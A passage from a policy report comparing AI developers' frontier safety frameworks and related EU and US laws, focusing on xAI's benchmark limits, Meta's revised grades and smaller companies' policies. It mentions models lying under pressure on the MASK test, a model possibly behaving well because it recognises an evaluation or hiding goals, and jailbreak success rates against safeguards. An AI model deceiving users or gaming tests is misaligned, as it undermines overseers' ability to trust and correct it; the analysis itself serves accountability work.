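If someone finds the same weakness three months after launch, the duties are vaguer. OpenAI promises to validate the evidence and review whether its safeguards are sufficient, and Amazon promises rapid remediation. Neither company sets a deadline or commits to withdrawing the model while it works on a fix. Microsoft's pause clause comes closest to requiring withdrawal, since it covers deployment and has no exception for models already on the market. But it would apply only once Microsoft had concluded that it couldn't sufficiently reduce the risk.

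### Counting clauses

METR's December 2025 comparison checked twelve frameworks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
| --- | --- |
| Deployment safeguards | 12 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
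| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation of capabilities | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine. Amazon had all but a condition for halting development.

The counts help find missing parts, but they don't measure how strong each part is. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all count as having conditions for halting development. OpenAI's halt applies at its Critical level, Google DeepMind's depends on its own judgment of acceptable risk, and Microsoft's on whether it can mitigate the risk. In the biological weapons example, only Microsoft would clearly have to stop development if its safeguards against misuse failed.

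A company can also have conditions for halting development without a clear trigger. NVIDIA was among the eight companies with halting conditions, but not among the nine with capability thresholds. METR cautions in *Published company policies*, its index of the documents, that listing a document does not mean it endorses the substance.

The counts can also go out of date quickly. METR assessed Anthropic on Version 2.2, which the company replaced two months later. Anthropic might still count as having conditions for halting development, because it promises to delay in two situations, but that promise is much narrower than the one METR counted.

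## xAI's benchmark limits

METR counted xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, among the nine companies with capability thresholds. Google DeepMind and Amazon set their thresholds by describing a dangerous ability, and they require safeguards for any model that has it. xAI instead set maximum scores on two tests and promised to deploy only models that stayed below both.

xAI adopted neither Google DeepMind's capability levels nor OpenAI's grades. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which already used the word "thresholds" and let companies define them by the safeguards in place, so it could have got the term there. What it did borrow from other developers was tests. xAI credits Anthropic for its measure of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, and it has measured persuasion with a word game from OpenAI.

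| Version | Limits a model had to meet |
| --- | --- |
| February 2025 draft | Example figures only |
| August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; lies on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in a test of honesty |
| December 2025 | The same two limits |
| June 2026 | No figures; xAI must judge the risk "acceptable" |

### The February 2025 draft

xAI's draft applied only to "future models not currently in development". xAI wrote each percentage limit as "X%", followed by an example. For the tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, it also gave a score that people or existing models had already reached.

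| Test | Example limit | Reference score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test: practical laboratory problems | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists, 35.4% for the best model |
| WMDP-Bio: multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA: fixing faulty laboratory instructions | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench: finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | 20% | 38.4% for the average expert |
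| WMDP-Cyber: multiple-choice questions on hacking | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |
| Cybench: hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model |
| MASK: honesty under pressure | Under 50% lying | None given |

GPT-4 was almost two years old by then, and without safeguards it would have exceeded both WMDP limits. xAI is unlikely to have planned a future Grok that knew less biology than GPT-4, so the limits make more sense for a model that refuses dangerous questions. xAI's statement that safeguards "are adequate only if Grok's performance on the relevant benchmarks is within stated thresholds" supports this reading.

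xAI also gave example limits for a model's apparent values, such as how strongly it prefers outcomes that bring it power. It said its plans for loss of control were "not yet fully developed".

xAI promised an updated version within three months but took six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune.

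### The August 2025 policy

On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) replaced the examples with two actual limits, which it called "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment".

xAI's first limit was an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions. The questions come from an internal test that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI had worked with outside experts to identify critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting round export controls or acquiring a listed pathogen. It uses filters to block help with those steps. Google DeepMind also looks for the obstacles between an attacker and a weapon, but it uses them to decide when a model has become dangerous, while xAI uses them to decide what a model should refuse.

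The second limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions. Testers pressure the model to say something false, then ask about the same fact neutrally and compare the answers. In one case the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no when asked neutrally, it has lied. Refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model with a dishonesty rate of 40 percent may not have told the truth in the other 60 percent of cases.

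Elsewhere the policy was weaker than the draft. xAI still listed the virology test, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench, but without limits. It set no limit for cyberattacks, saying outside testers had found its models less able than a human professional, and none for nuclear or radiological weapons, where it judged the risk acceptable. It also removed the sentence that made safeguards adequate "only if" a model met the thresholds. In August xAI said it "may" shut down a system that was making a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, rather than that it "would", as in the draft.

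xAI kept one exception from the draft. For a particular type of release, the expected benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with a high risk of cyber misuse that would help defenders more than attackers.

### What a release limit can detect

Suppose a model knows enough to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but its filters block 97 of every 100 restricted questions. The model would be within xAI's limit, but Google DeepMind would conclude that it had reached a critical capability level, and would have to write a safety case and consider whether its security was good enough. A much weaker model that answered 10 of every 100 restricted questions, all of them badly, would exceed xAI's limit without reaching any Google DeepMind threshold.

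xAI's limit is closest to OpenAI's 2023 limit on post-mitigation scores. But OpenAI also used pre-mitigation scores to decide how well to protect a model's weights. xAI did test its models' dangerous knowledge without safeguards, but no result on those tests required it to do anything. Its policy therefore had no point at which a more capable model needed better security.

A low answer rate also offers limited protection against a persistent user. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who rephrased a question 14 times would have about a 51 percent chance of getting an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a user can learn from each refusal, and a single trick that works on every question would defeat the safeguards. xAI didn't specify whether the limit also applied to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards.

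The MASK limit can detect a model that readily says false things when told to, but not one that behaves well because it recognises a test. xAI acknowledged in the policy that a model might change its behaviour if it could tell it was being evaluated.

A numerical limit is still much easier to check than a phrase like "significant uplift". If xAI publishes its score, anyone can compare it with the limit without knowing how the company interprets "significant". Outsiders can run MASK themselves, but not xAI's internal biology and chemistry questions. An answer rate also measures the safeguards directly, which a capability threshold doesn't. Amazon, for example, promises to test whether its safeguards work but sets no pass mark.

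### Grok Code Fast 1

xAI's numbers soon made a breach visible. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent on MASK for a new programming model. The limit of 50 percent was six days old. xAI released the model anyway, through its own interface for businesses and through partners' products.

xAI reported that the rate was higher than Grok 4's but didn't mention the limit. It suggested that safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every question that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited. A model trained this way might go along with a request to mislead someone. xAI then gave two reasons for not being concerned:

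- It intended the model for programming and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.
- The model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, so xAI considered the overall risk of misuse and loss of control low.

Some evidence supports the second reason. Grok Code Fast 1 scored 28.7 percent on the virology test, where Grok 4 scored about 60, and 22.5 percent on Cybench, where Grok 4 scored 43. A dishonest model is less dangerous if it is less capable. A company with capability thresholds would argue this way, but xAI's limit made no exception for weak models.

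The first reason is less convincing. xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general chat, and said this was why it repeated most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. Honesty also matters in programming, because a coding agent that misreports its work can leave its user with broken or unsafe software. xAI could more reasonably have argued that MASK was weak evidence of how the model behaves when coding, since it ran the test without the tools the model normally uses.

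xAI might also have relied on its exception for releases whose benefits outweigh a benchmark's risks. It didn't mention that clause in the card, and it argued that the risk was low, not that the benefits were large.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, pointed out the breach soon afterwards. He noted that the limit applied to deployment regardless of a model's capabilities or purpose, and that xAI hadn't directly acknowledged exceeding it. He also asked what account of losing control over AI would exclude coding agents. xAI hadn't reported whether the model met the other limit either. The card gave an answer rate of zero for a broad set of harmful requests, but no figure for the restricted biology and chemistry questions.

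Stein-Perlman had already criticised the limits themselves. He argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic loss of control, because it measures whether a model will lie under pressure, not whether it has goals of its own. A model with hidden goals might answer honestly so that its developer would trust and deploy it. He thought 50 percent was far too high even if MASK were relevant. He also warned that the score would mean less once xAI started training models to improve it. He preferred methods that look for hidden problems or limit the damage a misaligned model can do.

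He was less critical of the restricted-question limit, which he thought was on the right track. But he objected that a fixed list of questions doesn't show how safeguards hold up against real users, and said xAI should have had skilled testers try to break them. He reported that after xAI announced its safeguards, Grok 4 still gave instructions for making the nerve agent sarin in response to a direct request. The model later refused the request.

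If Stein-Perlman is right about MASK, Grok Code Fast 1's score of 71.9 percent is of little use in judging how dangerous the model was. It is more useful for judging xAI's policy, because the company exceeded one of the policy's only two numerical limits within a week and released the model without explaining why the limit didn't apply.

### Later Grok models

xAI continued to publish scores. The next results come from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

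| Model | Dishonesty on MASK | Restricted biology and chemistry questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | No figure |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Filter missed 3% in biology and 0% in chemistry; 20% and 12% under attack |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% on a modified version | "Almost all" direct requests refused |

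Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit in one of its two modes. Users can have it reason before answering or skip that step for speed, and without reasoning it lied on 63 percent of the questions. xAI described this as a noticeable increase but again didn't mention the limit. In xAI's tests, adding an instruction to be truthful cut the rate to 21 percent with reasoning and 54 percent without, though the latter was still above the limit. xAI advised developers who needed truthful answers to use the instruction and keep reasoning on.

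The Grok 4 Fast card also gave reason to doubt a safeguard in xAI's August policy. In the policy, xAI said it used the system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, to tell its models not to deceive users. In the card, xAI said in one place that it had done this and in another that the deployed prompt contained no such instruction.

Grok 4.1's reasoning mode met the MASK limit by one percentage point. xAI reported that honesty training had made the model lie less, but Grok 4 had scored better, at 43 percent.

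Its card also has the closest thing to a published result for the restricted-question limit. The filter's miss rates on plain questions were below 1 in 20. When testers used prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text to mislead the system, the rates rose to 1 in 5 for biology and about 1 in 8 for chemistry. Whether that broke the limit depends on whether the limit covered attacks. The model may also have refused some questions that the filter missed, so it could have answered a smaller share.

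xAI corrected an error in the same card. It had meant to run its general test of harmful requests in six languages, but the figures in earlier cards covered only English. With all the languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7 percent of those requests with reasoning and 5 percent without. These figures aren't comparable with the near-zero rates xAI had reported for earlier models.

In December 2025, xAI (2025) renamed its policy the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and kept both limits word for word. It added regular audits by the staff responsible for each risk, reviews before deployment, and a check before wide internal use for dangers such as evading oversight. It also adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk and cited the Frontier Model Forum as a source of good practice. It didn't mention that two of its models had exceeded the MASK limit.

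xAI released Grok 4.20 under that version. The model scored 27 percent, well within the limit, but xAI had modified the test and didn't explain how. The company also gave no answer rate for restricted questions, so readers couldn't check whether the model met the second limit.

### The June 2026 framework

Neither number is in the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026. xAI (2026) no longer names MASK or any other benchmark, and commits to proceed only if it judges a model's risks acceptable, with a margin of security. It refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without specifying any. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does have a section on risk tiers, which covers the same four areas: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

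xAI's numerical limits applied only to deployment, but the new framework's test of acceptable risk also covers development, and xAI must now do a full risk assessment at least once a year. Much of the new wording comes from European rules. The framework formally commits xAI to more, but only xAI can say whether it has met those commitments, because the final decision depends on "an overall judgment" of the evidence.

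Two weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 0.67 percent. By then the company was doing business as SpaceXAI, and it had launched the model on 8 July, six days before the date on the card, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new score can't be compared with the earlier 27 percent or with the old limit, because xAI had switched to MASK-Rectified, its own regraded version of the benchmark. This version doesn't count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, which is a reasonable correction for cases like the zoo assistant. xAI also described the result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", whereas under the previous framework a score of 50 percent or more was supposed to prevent deployment.

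Grok 4.6 also improved on dangerous questions, refusing all of those asked in biology and chemistry, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). With its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 had refused 97.9 percent of the biology questions and 96.7 percent of the chemistry questions. Both models would have met a limit of 1 in 20, although xAI doesn't say whether these are the questions it built with SecureBio. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* also lists a Grok 4.7, so Grok 4.6 is no longer the newest model.

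In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI describes its thresholds in the same terms as the source frameworks, saying that its June framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that the model's dangerous knowledge falls below them. But the framework contains no such definitions, so a reader can't tell how close the model came. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the virology test, about three times the 22.1 percent that xAI's 2025 draft gave for expert virologists. A high score on laboratory problems doesn't prove that a model can help someone build a weapon. xAI concludes that the model offers limited help to "an already-trained actor", but the weapons thresholds at Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI are mainly about people with little or no training.

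## Meta, G42, Magic, NVIDIA, Cohere and Naver

Six more companies published frameworks between mid-2024 and early 2025. Meta and G42 kept most of the structure of the source frameworks. Magic kept the outline but left the detailed tests for later. Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere set no capability thresholds, according to METR, though each kept a few other parts.

| Company | Words | Structure | Duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
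| Meta | "High", "critical", "uplift" | Three risk grades, each with its own security and release rules | Stop development if a critical risk can't be mitigated (2025); continue only with safeguards (2026) |
| G42 | "Capability thresholds", "mitigation levels" | Thresholds paired with graded safeguards | Restrict deployment or pause development if safeguards fall short |
| Magic | "ARA", "dramatic acceleration" | Illustrative thresholds behind a coding test | Halt development if dangerous-capability tests aren't ready |
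| Naver | "Loss of control" | A testing schedule | Deploy only with effective safeguards |
| NVIDIA | "Frontier", "CBRN" | Risk categories that depend on a model's use | Pause development "when necessary" |
| Cohere | "Frontier" | Safeguards against risks to business customers | Get the Chief Scientist's approval |

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. METR listed no revisions by the other five as of December 2025.

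### Meta's 2025 framework

Meta (2025) began with six catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how someone could cause that outcome, and gave examples of the abilities a model would need to help. One outcome was the spread of known weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one of its scenarios, a small group of such people learns enough to succeed at complex laboratory work.

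Meta gave two main reasons for this approach. The outcomes it wants to prevent change less than model capabilities do, so its thresholds should last longer. It also wanted to avoid rating a model as dangerous just because it had an ability with both good and harmful uses.

Google DeepMind also starts by looking for paths to severe harm, but sets its threshold at the minimal abilities a model would need. Meta set its threshold at whether the model would make a scenario work. Meta's test is closer to what both companies care about but harder to run, and outsiders couldn't repeat it because Meta kept the detailed steps of its scenarios private.

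Meta graded models as moderate, high or critical risk. It could release a moderate-risk model, could not release a high-risk one, and had to stop developing a critical-risk one. OpenAI's 2023 limits on post-mitigation scores had the same three steps. The Seoul commitments contain no such grades, so OpenAI is the most likely source, perhaps through the extracts that METR published in 2024.

However, Meta made its critical grade much harder to reach than OpenAI's. A model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model, and the risk had to be one that Meta could not mitigate. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that it was unclear whether a model would still qualify if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing.

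Meta's definitions of "high" and "critical" left a gap. Suppose Meta and another company each had a model that could guide a novice through the same attack. Each could argue that the attack might happen without its own model, so neither model would be critical. On a literal reading, Meta's model wouldn't be high either, because that grade covered models that gave significant uplift but did not enable any scenario. Meta would probably have treated such a model as high anyway.

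Meta labelled the critical grade "Stop development", but its procedure was a pause that could end in two ways. Meta would pause as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario. It would then try to reduce the risk to moderate and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found a barrier, it would add the barrier to the framework as a new scenario and grade the model again, which could lower the grade to high. If it found none, it would not develop the model further until it had identified adequate mitigations.

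For example, a model might enable a small group to make a pathogen, but Meta might then find that the group still couldn't spread it. Meta could add spreading the pathogen as a new scenario and lower the model's grade. The lower grade might well be accurate, but this step let Meta move its threshold after seeing the results.

### What happened to "Stop development"

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, is the second version of the policy. In 2025 Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical threshold and couldn't be mitigated, "we will stop development" and apply the measures in its table of grades. In 2026 Meta kept nearly the same sentence but removed the words about stopping, leaving only the measures in the table, so how much the promise changed depends on what the table says.

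| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical: trigger | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk |
| Critical: label | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Critical: condition for further development | Meta has identified adequate mitigations, or has found another barrier | Catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
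| Critical: access to the model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" |
| High: trigger | Significant uplift towards a scenario | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario |
| High: label | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |

In the explanation after the table, Meta sets a stricter condition than the table's undefined "acceptable levels". It will continue developing a critical model only if its risk assessments are complete and it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also says the necessary limits on access to the weights are "functionally incompatible with continued active development". A critical finding should therefore still halt work on the model, at least for a time, even though the table alone makes the new duty look much weaker.

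Under that stricter condition, Meta has to show that its safeguards work, whereas in 2025 it only had to identify them. The trigger is also broader, because a model can now be classed as critical for what it might do during development, before anyone outside Meta has used it. But Meta has given itself two standards for continuing, and under pressure it could choose the looser one. It also dropped the requirement to pause as soon as a model appeared to enable a scenario. Meta still has a duty to halt, but it is now harder to tell when it would have breached that duty.

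The rule for high-risk models changed more clearly. In 2025 Meta said that it would not release a high-risk model externally and that it would reduce the model's risk to moderate, but it didn't make clear whether it could then release the model. Meta can now release a model once its risk has been reduced in this way. In July 2026 it released Muse Spark 1.1, which had reached the high threshold before mitigation, after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). On a strict reading, the 2025 policy would not have allowed that release.

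Meta defines "substantially contribute" as being a material factor in an outcome. This removes much of the problem with "uniquely enable", since a model can be a material factor in an attack even if a rival's model could have helped instead. Meta's change log says "substantially contribute" replaced "uniquely enable" as the main standard for both the high and critical grades. The change to the high grade is smaller than this suggests, because Meta had already based that grade on significant uplift. "Uniquely enable" also remains in one of the two ways to reach the critical grade.

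Meta also changed its baseline in 2026. Its framework covers only outcomes that people can't already bring about, and Meta specified that this means without general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind had adopted a similar baseline seven months earlier. But Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If Meta relies on such a study, a rival's release can still make Meta's model look less dangerous, because the comparison group could use the rival's model.

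Meta listed the new labels in its change log. Its public announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called the framework "more rigorous" and described the new risk areas and reports, but not the removal of "Stop development".

### What Meta borrowed and added in 2026

OpenAI drew on Meta's framework in April 2025, and a year later Meta's framework used some of OpenAI's wording. OpenAI had said that some of its Research Categories needed more "research and threat modeling before they can be rigorously measured". Meta uses the same words for dangers it isn't yet ready to grade, such as nuclear weapons and AI that controls drones or power grids. The two companies clearly drew on each other's work, or on the same advice.

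Meta also added loss of control, which it had left out in 2025. It looks for two failures, losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it in use. One sign of the first would be "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", a phrase that Google DeepMind had used, without figures, for an AI research threshold in September 2025. Meta made the borrowed phrase more precise by adding a measure. Across several fields, a model reaches the top of new benchmarks within six months of their release, and does so for at least two recent benchmarks per field within 18 months.

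The cybersecurity tests are also more specific than those in most of the source frameworks. Meta starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75 percent in every category, Meta grades it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally grades it high and won't deploy it before running harder tests, such as having it break into a realistic company network without setting off any alarms. The 75 percent limit is fairly cautious because, if attempts were independent, a model with only about a 13 percent chance of solving each challenge per attempt would solve about 75 percent of them within ten attempts.

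Some of Meta's other limits resemble xAI's. Both companies have used MASK, the test of honesty under pressure, and biology questions from SecureBio. Meta's example limits are looser:

- On MASK, a model must score at least 40 percent. If that is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, it could lie in up to 60 percent of them, while xAI's limit was under 50 percent.
- On BioTIER, SecureBio's test of whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests, at least 80 percent of responses must be refusals or otherwise safe. When testers try to get past the safeguards, the figure falls to 40 percent. xAI had allowed answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions.

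The companies use different biology questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Meta sets a separate limit for attacks, a point xAI left open. But a model could meet that limit while giving unsafe answers to more than half of the dangerous questions under attack. Meta says it may raise the figures for more capable models, and it also requires other strong evidence that its safeguards hold up.

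Meta applies the MASK limit only to models that have reached certain abilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours or more. xAI had no such condition, so its limit also applied to a programming model that it considered too weak to be dangerous.

### G42's paired levels

G42 stayed closer to the source frameworks than Meta did. Its framework has two capability thresholds, one for biology and one for cyber. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or if it helps design novel weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks in a way that could cause critical damage.

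Each of G42's thresholds corresponds to two kinds of safeguard, both graded from 1 to 4. Deployment Mitigation Levels cover misuse of a deployed model, and Security Mitigation Levels cover theft. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels put both under one number, although by 2025 Anthropic had separate standards for deployment and security within a level. If G42 can't reach the deployment level that a model needs, it must restrict the model's deployment, and if it can't reach the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. Anthropic's 2025 policy had similar rules.

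G42 adopted many of the earlier frameworks' obligations as well as their terms, but its upper levels are unfinished. It plans to define more advanced thresholds, with stronger safeguards, only after a model has reached one of the current ones. Security levels 3 and 4 are also hard to tell apart, because both must resist concerted theft attempts supported by state programmes.

If G42's model scores lower on the relevant benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below the threshold too. METR included a similar first step in its template for developers behind the frontier. This shortcut saves smaller companies from repeating expensive studies, but it becomes less useful as the leading models cross the thresholds, because G42 then has to compare its models with older and weaker ones.

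G42 said in its press release that the framework also had clear thresholds for "autonomous decision-making risks", but in its own summary G42 lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition.

### Magic's thresholds and who wrote them first

Magic published its policy in July 2024, two months after Google DeepMind published its first framework. Magic's four threat models (cyberattacks, AI research, autonomy and biology) match Google DeepMind's four domains. OpenAI's list at the time included persuasion, which Magic left out. Google DeepMind is therefore a plausible source for Magic's list, even though Magic used METR's name for the autonomy risk.

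The wording of Magic's AI research threshold is harder to trace. It describes a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling", and Anthropic's policy has the same phrase without the word "compute". Magic's policy came out three months before Anthropic introduced its AI research threshold in October 2024. Anthropic may have taken the phrase from Magic, or Magic may have seen a draft of Anthropic's policy. It is at least as likely that both got the phrase from a shared adviser, since both companies used ideas from METR.

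Magic's cyber threshold included a model that cut an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold. Google DeepMind later used a tenfold cut too, in February 2025, but ten is such a common round number that the match could easily be chance.

Magic called these thresholds illustrative. Its working trigger was a score above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. If a model exceeded that score at the end of training, Magic had to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and safeguards to its policy before it released the model or developed it much further. If the tests weren't ready, Magic would halt development until they were.

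This is one of the firmest triggers in any of the later frameworks, because anyone with access to the model could check it. For a company that made coding models, a coding score was also an early warning that was easy to measure, though it was weak evidence of ability in biology. Magic was much vaguer about what it would do once the tests existed. If a model crossed a "red-line", Magic's safety measures could include delaying or pausing development "in the worst case". Magic could also raise the 50 percent trigger if public evidence showed that more capable models were safe, but only with its board's approval.

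### Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere

All three companies signed the Seoul commitments, which require thresholds for intolerable risk but don't require them to be based on capabilities. The lack of capability thresholds therefore doesn't by itself break the commitments. But in the passages METR collected, none of the three defines a level of severe risk that it would refuse to accept.

Naver reused the testing schedule from Google DeepMind's first framework. It aims to evaluate its AI systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold, and it suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. Google DeepMind's schedule had the same two figures, and Naver is very unlikely to have arrived at both independently. But Google DeepMind meant its schedule to catch a model before it reached a dangerous level. Naver didn't define any such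 level, so its testers wouldn't know which results should worry them.

Under Naver's broad rule for release, it should deploy a system only if the safeguards have proved effective. Naver also says that, in theory, some special-purpose systems should not be deployed at all. Its board, or the board's risk management committee, makes the final decision on risks that staff refer to it, whereas executives decide at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

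NVIDIA sorts risk by what a model can do, what it is for and how independently it acts, so the same model could fall into different categories in different products. This makes sense for a company whose customers adapt its models to their own uses. NVIDIA also plans to limit how freely customers can retrain frontier models with its tools. Besides running formal tests, it interviews its engineers to find early warning signs that a benchmark might miss.

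If a model shows frontier capabilities before deployment, NVIDIA will at first give only essential staff access to the weights. That has the form of an if-then commitment, but NVIDIA decides what counts as "frontier capabilities". Its promise to pause development "when necessary" has no trigger, so it would be almost impossible to show that NVIDIA had broken it.

Cohere explains most directly why its approach is different. The company sells AI to businesses, so Cohere (2025) prioritizes the risks "most salient to enterprises". Those customers consider a model safe if it doesn't produce harmful outputs and nobody can break into their systems or data. Cohere's list of risks therefore includes malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Its safeguards are ordinary for a software supplier, such as access controls, filters and human review, with tighter limits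 on access to the weights of unreleased models.

A bank is much more likely to suffer from leaked records or biased lending decisions than from a pathogen, so preventing those harms is a reasonable priority for Cohere's products. But it does less to meet the Seoul commitments, which concern severe risks to the public. If a Cohere model could help someone make a weapon, most of the people in danger would not be Cohere's customers. Cohere's Chief Scientist decides whether a product is safe and secure enough to release, and customers can run further tests before they use it.

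## Terms taken from European and American law

Until 2025, frontier safety frameworks were voluntary, and no law set a specific penalty for a company that broke its own framework. The European Union published a code of practice for advanced AI models in July 2025. That September, California enacted SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Both drew on ideas from the companies' frameworks, and several companies have since rewritten theirs to match.

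### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show that they comply by signing the voluntary Code of Practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), seven of the twelve companies with frameworks have signed the code's safety chapter: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show compliance another way.

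Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out what signatories must do. Each company needs a "Safety and Security Framework", and before it puts a model on the market it must take four steps:

1. Identify the model's systemic risks. Every signatory has to include four: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk, using tests of the model, scenarios and other evidence.
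3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, by criteria described in the framework.
4. If they aren't, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

The criteria in the third step include risk tiers. The Code, as quoted by METR, requires companies to define tiers by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. In the framework, they must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. A company whose best model was in its second tier for cyberattacks would therefore need to define a third, describe the safeguards it would require, and estimate when a model would reach it.

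Companies still choose how much risk to accept, and they can update their frameworks. A company that does so must record how and why in a changelog and give the EU's AI Office the full new version within five business days, so the regulator would at least see the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes a little too far when it argues that fixing the tiers in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a launch.

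The Code also goes beyond what most companies were doing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that they typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one company gives a few vetted laboratories access to its model and the other releases its model's weights.

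### SB 53 and the New York law

SB 53 requires a frontier AI framework from developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The framework must cover catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

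California also settled whether other companies' models count as existing tools, a question Amazon had left open. A developer can disregard the risk from information that is already public only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", so a rival's chatbot doesn't count. Google DeepMind had taken the same approach a week before the governor signed the law.

| | EU Code | SB 53 |
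| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Binding on large developers |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | The company describes how it defines and assesses them |
| Release | Only if the company finds the risks acceptable | The company describes how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding |
| Access to the framework | Full text for the AI Office | Public, with some redactions allowed |
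| Changes | Changelog with reasons | Publication within 30 days, with a justification for material changes |
| Regular review | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar structure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The governor's office said the act would take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a law on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

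### What the lawmakers borrowed

California's legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some weren't reporting enough. The legislature's term "Frontier AI Framework" was also the title of Meta's February 2025 policy, but the words are too common to show that legislators took the term from Meta.

SB 53's list of required subjects is better evidence. It covers capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, outside assessment, internal governance and updates, all of which METR had found in the source frameworks in 2024. But SB 53 doesn't require conditions for halting development or deployment, which METR had also found in all three. A company has to describe how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model, but it doesn't have to say what would make it decide against release.

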